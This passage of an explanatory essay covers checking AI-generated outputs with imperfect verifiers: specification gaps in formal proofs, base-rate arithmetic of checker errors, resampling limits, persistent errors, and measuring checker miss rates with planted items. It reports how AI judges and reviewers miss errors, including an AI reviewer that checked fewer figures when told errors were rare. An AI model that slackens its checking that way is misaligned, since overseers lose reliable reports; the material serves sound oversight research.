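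Someone also has to confirm that the proof is about the real program. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code asked a model to translate a software kit into Lean, which led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't prove the code correct. The model wrote both the formal version of the code and the specification, and either could differ from what the developers intended. They work for a company that sells verification services, and they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to prove. Working directly on compiled code, as in the project on 123 libraries, avoids the need for a separate formal version, but people still have to judge whether the specification is right.

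One way to reduce that work is to use the same specification for many tasks. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI translated programs and proofs from Rocq into Lean. People wrote a single generator that produces the specification for each translation, so human oversight stayed the same however many items the AI translated. Theorem Labs reports that this was 350 times faster than manual verification. The method works for translation because every new version must match the old one. The features of an ordinary program share no such requirement, so someone still has to decide what each one should do.

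## When the checker makes mistakes

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume that every check is correct. Lean comes close to this for formal proofs, but people, test suites and AI judges all accept some invalid outputs and reject some valid ones. The harm from these errors depends on how common valid outputs are.

Suppose 5 percent of a generator's outputs are valid, and the checker is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether or not the output is valid. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are valid, and the checker accepts 47.5 of them on average. It also accepts 5 percent of the 950 invalid ones, which is another 47.5. Half of the accepted outputs are therefore invalid, although the checker is right 95 percent of the time. In general,

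valid share of accepted outputs = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × β)

where p is the share of outputs that are valid, a is the chance that the checker accepts a valid output, and β is the chance that it accepts an invalid one. If 70 percent of outputs are valid, as with GPT-6 Astra's First Proof solutions, the same checker brings the valid share to 98 percent.

If three checkers make independent errors, their majority is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time, and the valid share of accepted outputs rises from 50 to about 88 percent. This takes three checks per output, or about 2.1 if the third checker looks only when the first two disagree. A second check given just to the outputs that passed the first raises the valid share to 95 percent and takes only about 1.1 checks per output in total. The second check also rejects more valid outputs, since about 10 percent of them fail at least one of the two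 checks, but a user who can easily generate more outputs can replace them.

### Why drawing more outputs doesn't help

Someone looking for one valid output stops when an output passes. With the checker above, that output is invalid half the time, however many outputs the user is willing to draw. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first set out this limit. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single problem:

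chance of ending with a valid output = valid share of accepted outputs × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the share of outputs that the checker accepts and N is the number of draws. In the example s is 9.5 percent, so ten draws succeed 32 percent of the time and 50 draws succeed almost 50 percent of the time. The 50 outputs include at least one valid output 92 percent of the time, but further draws can't raise the success rate above 50 percent.

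More attempts can do harm when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a generator is right 90 percent of the time on half of the problems and 5 percent of the time on the other half. Using a valid output gains 1 point, and using an invalid one loses 2. If the first output fails its check, the problem is probably a hard one, but a second attempt still gains 0.07 points on average. If that fails too, the problem is almost certainly hard, and a third attempt would lose 0.03 points on average. The user should stop after two attempts even if generating and checking outputs takes no time or money.

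Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that language models wrote for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They checked the programs with the original tests and used a much larger set of tests to determine which were correct. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed the original tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. When that penalty exceeded the benefit of a correct program, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

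Later studies have confirmed the limit for AI judges. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. It predicted the gain from resampling by subtracting the generator's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were valid. In tests of 144 generator-checker pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, the prediction matched the results more closely as attempts increased.

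Checkers still make mistakes when generators improve, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this for AI checkers on 12 benchmarks, and also found that checkers rejected more correct answers on hard problems. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o.

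That is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that passing programs from weak models are more likely to be wrong, because weak models make many more mistakes. If a model is right 10 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 12 percent of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 3 percent of its passing programs are wrong.

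A checker that gives scores can compensate for a stronger generator by raising its pass mark, which a fixed set of tests can't do. A checker that almost never accepts an invalid output, such as a proof checker, avoids the limit. If it sometimes rejects valid outputs, the user only has to draw more samples.

False rejections matter more to someone who can't try again. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an AI agent fixed 32.5 percent of reported faults with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts through an AI checker lowered the rate to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected some correct repairs.

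### Errors that repetition can't remove

The calculation with three checkers assumed that each one errs at random. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes random errors from persistent ones, where the learner gets the same wrong answer every time it asks about the same item. For example, a reviewer who believes a false lemma will accept it every time, while a tired reviewer who overlooks a line may see it the next day.

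Repeating a check quickly removes random errors but not consistent ones. If each check has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the checker misjudges the same 3 percent of items every time, and random errors bring its total error rate to 5 percent, a majority of three raises the valid share in the earlier example from 50 to only 62 percent, and unlimited repetition raises it to 63 percent.

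Different checkers can share persistent errors too. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. For a third of these answers, at least six of the judges accepted the answer as correct. Using the majority of nine verdicts from randomly chosen judges, instead of a single verdict, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for correct answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong ones. The share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, and nine verdicts raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

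More votes help only if they increase the acceptance of valid outputs by a larger factor than the acceptance of invalid ones. Adding unrelated checkers may help more than adding similar ones. Lu and colleagues found that AI checkers brought larger gains when they judged answers from a different family of models than when they judged their own.

Persistent errors also change what the theorems guarantee. If a checker always gives the same answer for the same output, the learner in effect learns the checker's own validity rule. If at most 1 percent of a trained generator's outputs are invalid under that rule, the share that is truly invalid can be as high as 1 percent plus the share that the checker wrongly accepts. The theorems' other assumptions must also hold for the checker's rule. For example, the true rule may have a low VC dimension while the checker's rule, with its exceptions, does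 not.

Methods that draw wide conclusions from a few answers are especially vulnerable to checker mistakes. In the earlier example of a limit on text length, repeated halving found the boundary in 11 checks. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, all 11 are right only 57 percent of the time, and one mistake can send the search into the wrong half. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of getting all 11 right to 99 percent, but takes 55 checks. Repetition does not help if the checker makes the same mistake every time. If it wrongly accepts a text of 1,200 characters when the limit is 1,000, a learner designed to produce no invalid outputs will accept every text between those lengths.

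Angluin and colleagues show that some classes remain learnable even if an adversary chooses the persistent errors, provided there are few of them. Examples include languages that finite automata recognise and rules in the form of decision trees. But the learner must also be able to submit a complete rule and get a correct counterexample if the rule is wrong. Angluin had earlier doubted that people could answer this kind of question.

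### Certification and training with an unreliable checker

If a checker misses a share β of invalid outputs, a generator with an invalidity of ε2 appears to have an invalidity of only (1 − β) × ε2. The error-free certification test therefore needs about 1/(1 − β) times as many checks. At a 1 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, the number rises from 299 to 373 if the checker misses a fifth of invalid outputs, and to 598 if it misses half. A tester who stops at 299 when the checker misses half has shown only that invalidity is below 2 percent.

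False rejections, by contrast, can make a good generator fail. If the checker rejects 5 percent of valid outputs, even a perfect generator has less than one chance in a million of passing 299 checks. When these errors are random, the tester can recheck each rejected output and count it as invalid only after three rejections. If the checker also misses 5 percent of invalid outputs on each check, the test needs 348 outputs and about 366 checks. A perfect generator then passes 96 percent of the time.

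Checker errors do more harm in training by exclusion, because the learner permanently discards every model that could produce an item on its exclusion list. If the checker wrongly rejects a valid item that the best fully valid model can produce, the learner discards that model. In the needle example, every model outputs 0 half the time, so a single false rejection of 0 eliminates them all.

The earlier illustration of that algorithm used 138,000 checks. If the checker randomly rejects 5 percent of valid outputs, thousands of them could end up on the exclusion list. If the learner instead excludes an output only after five rejections in a row, the chance of excluding even one valid output is at most 4.3 percent. A checker that misses 5 percent of invalid outputs on each check would reject an invalid output five times in a row 77 percent of the time, so each round needs about 30 percent more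 outputs.

This doesn't help against persistent false rejections. If a reviewer always rejects proofs in an unfamiliar style, the generator learns to avoid that style. Its loss then rises, even though every guarantee still holds under the reviewer's rule.

### Questions people can't answer

In 1992 Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported a well-known failure with human oracles. They tried to teach a computer to tell handwritten digits apart, such as a 5 and a 7. Bary (2015) describes the experiment in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*. Baum's original algorithm takes one image of each digit and searches along the line between them for the point where one turns into the other, asking a person to label each image it tries. Lang and Baum expected people to make mistakes typing these labels, so they let each person scan through the blended images with a mouse and click on the one at the edge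 of recognisability.

Three standard methods that learned from additional real examples all did better than the classifier trained on people's clicks. So did a baseline that used no clicks and placed the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. The clicks had therefore made the classifier worse than this baseline. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse than the classifier trained on clicks.

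Many researchers concluded that membership queries were useless in practice. Bary objects that finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task, and that the algorithm ignored the extra examples its competitors received. She proposes asking only about items that differ slightly from real ones, such as a sentence with one word changed. Angluin and colleagues suggest letting people answer "I don't know", since it hardly matters how the final rule classifies a blur if nobody can say whether it is a 5 or a 7.

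Generated outputs are usually easier to judge than these blurs, but the experiment suggests a problem for active learning. An efficient learner asks about items close to the boundary between valid and invalid, where people may be least consistent. Calculations of the savings from such learners assume that answers are error-free for borderline items as well as clear ones.

### When errors are rare

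Even a capable checker may stop looking carefully if errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise total time, including time spent later on missed errors. If a draft contains an error, the worker has a constant chance per minute of finding it. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed error takes 600. The best checking time then depends on how often the drafts are wrong.

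| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Drafts with an error after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the worker saves time but the finished work gets no better. A certificate based on such checks would also be misleading. When 1 percent of outputs are invalid, the worker misses 85 percent of the errors, so a valid test at that limit would need about 1,960 checks that find no error, instead of 299. A tester therefore has to specify how thorough each check should be and can't rely on the checks people make in their normal work.

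The worker may also trust the AI too much. If 10 percent of drafts contain errors but the worker believes that 1 percent do, checking takes less than a minute instead of more than 12, and the share of missed errors rises from 8 to 85 percent. The worker loses about 34 minutes per draft, including the time lost later to those errors.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, which checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

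Lijo also discusses Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of consultants. On a task the researchers chose because it lay just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much. But Lijo notes that even people who knew the AI's true error rate would check little if mistakes had little consequence for them, and that the published data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

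### Adding an expensive checker to a cheap one

Many organisations have both a cheap checker and a better one that they can't afford to use every time. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, study how to divide the work. In their example, a medical resident labels images cheaply but sometimes wrongly, and a physician's labels serve as the truth. The learner repeats four steps:

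1. Find the images on which the remaining candidate rules disagree.
2. Have both people label a sample of these images, and learn to predict where their labels differ.
3. Send the physician the images on which the learner predicts a difference, and send the resident the rest.
4. Use the answers to narrow down the candidate rules.

In step 2, predicting a difference where none exists wastes some of the physician's time, while missing a real difference puts a wrong label in the data. Enough wrong labels would lead the learner to the wrong rule. The algorithm therefore keeps missed differences below a strict limit and, within that limit, sends the physician as few images as possible.

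How much labeling the resident saves the physician depends on where the resident errs. Suppose the learner predicts labels from a weighted total of 100 features, the best such rule is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the learner wants an error rate within one percentage point of that. If the resident's errors fall in a predictable region that covers at most 10 percent of the images, the physician has to label about 21,000 images instead of 101,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and assume the images are spread evenly over a ball. If the resident is unreliable on exactly the borderline images, the learner sends nearly all of those to the physician and saves nothing in the later rounds.

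The method works only if the resident's errors are predictable. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) extends it to random errors, and the learner doesn't need to know in advance how accurate the resident's labels are.

In experiments by Kiyani and colleagues, sending only doubtful steps to an exact checker solved 43.1 percent of small Sudoku puzzles with 2.9 exact checks per puzzle. Checking every step exactly solved 44.2 percent with 5.3, and using the approximate checker alone solved 33.6 percent. On the hardest mathematics problems, the approximate checker's scores were less decisive and the reduction in exact checks was smaller.

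Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, show that such an arrangement can go badly wrong if nobody measures the cheap checker's errors. They had GPT-4o mini judge answers to school mathematics questions without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 55 percent of those from a model with 14 billion. On harder problems, the stronger GPT-4.1 missed about 5 percent of wrong answers, but it rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15 percent of the correct ones.

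Rajput and colleagues then trained a model on corrected versions of the answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. The model got worse, although they had hoped it would improve. The true share of wrong answers reaching users varied between 14 and 32 percent over the rounds of training. An estimate based on GPT-4o mini's own verdicts stayed near 3 percent throughout, because it couldn't include the errors GPT-4o mini missed.

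Rajput and colleagues also simulated a training loop that did work, in which the error rate fell from 33 percent to 25 percent and then stopped improving. Sending a random 40 percent of items to a perfect checker, and training on the corrections, lowered it only to 22 percent. They explain that the cheap checker could already judge most of those items. Using four cheap checkers with independent blind spots lowered the error rate to 14 percent, but real checkers often share blind spots, as Iyengar's eight judges did.

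Random audits are much better at revealing a checker's mistakes than at fixing them. In the simulation, the imperfect checker's verdicts implied an error rate of about 5 percent. A perfect check of 100 random outputs would have found about 25 errors, far more than the 5 or so expected at that rate.

### Measuring a checker's error rate

A tester without a perfect checker can measure the checker's errors by planting items whose validity is already known. If the tester hides 100 invalid items among the outputs and the checker misses ten, the miss rate β is probably about 10 percent, and the tester can be 97.5 percent confident that it is below 17.6 percent. The tester then needs 446 clean checks to certify a 1 percent limit on invalid outputs at the same confidence, which keeps the total risk of a false certificate at 5 percent. The tester can measure false rejections in the same way by planting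 valid items, which can come from published examples if the checker won't recognise them.

Ordinary outputs contain too few errors to give a reliable measure of a checker's detection rate. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives the example of a system in which 2 percent of outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests sampling equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then reweighting the results to match the real mix.

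The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that none of them found were all deletions of information, so a test that planted only false statements would have missed this shared weakness. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades planted errors from subtle to blatant. Almost every reviewer found more of the blatant ones, so planting obvious errors makes a checker look better than it is.

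Planting errors also makes them more common, which may make the checker more careful. That is useful during a certification test, as long as the tester mixes in planted items throughout. But the test may then underestimate the checker's miss rate in everyday work, where errors are rarer.

A tester can estimate the rate of random errors without planted items by having outputs checked twice. If one person checks the same outputs twice, without remembering the first verdicts, and the verdicts differ 9.5 percent of the time, random errors affect about 5 percent of the checks. With two people, the tester can also estimate how many invalid outputs both missed. Suppose the first finds 40 invalid outputs, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first person found 24 of the second's 30, or 80 percent, which suggests that the first person's list of 40 contains 80 percent of all the invalid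 outputs, for a total of 50. Together they found 46, so they missed about four.

This estimate assumes that the two people miss errors independently and that every output they flagged is invalid. If another 25 outputs contain a mistake that neither of them could recognise, their lists and the estimate of four stay the same. Agreement between checkers can mislead in the same way. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100 percent of the time. In another of her examples, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree on 90 percent, but graders with the same pass rates would agree on 82 percent by chance.

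The tester should repeat these measurements whenever the generator changes. In the experiment by Rajput and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's miss rate rose from 12 to 55 percent even though the checker stayed the same.
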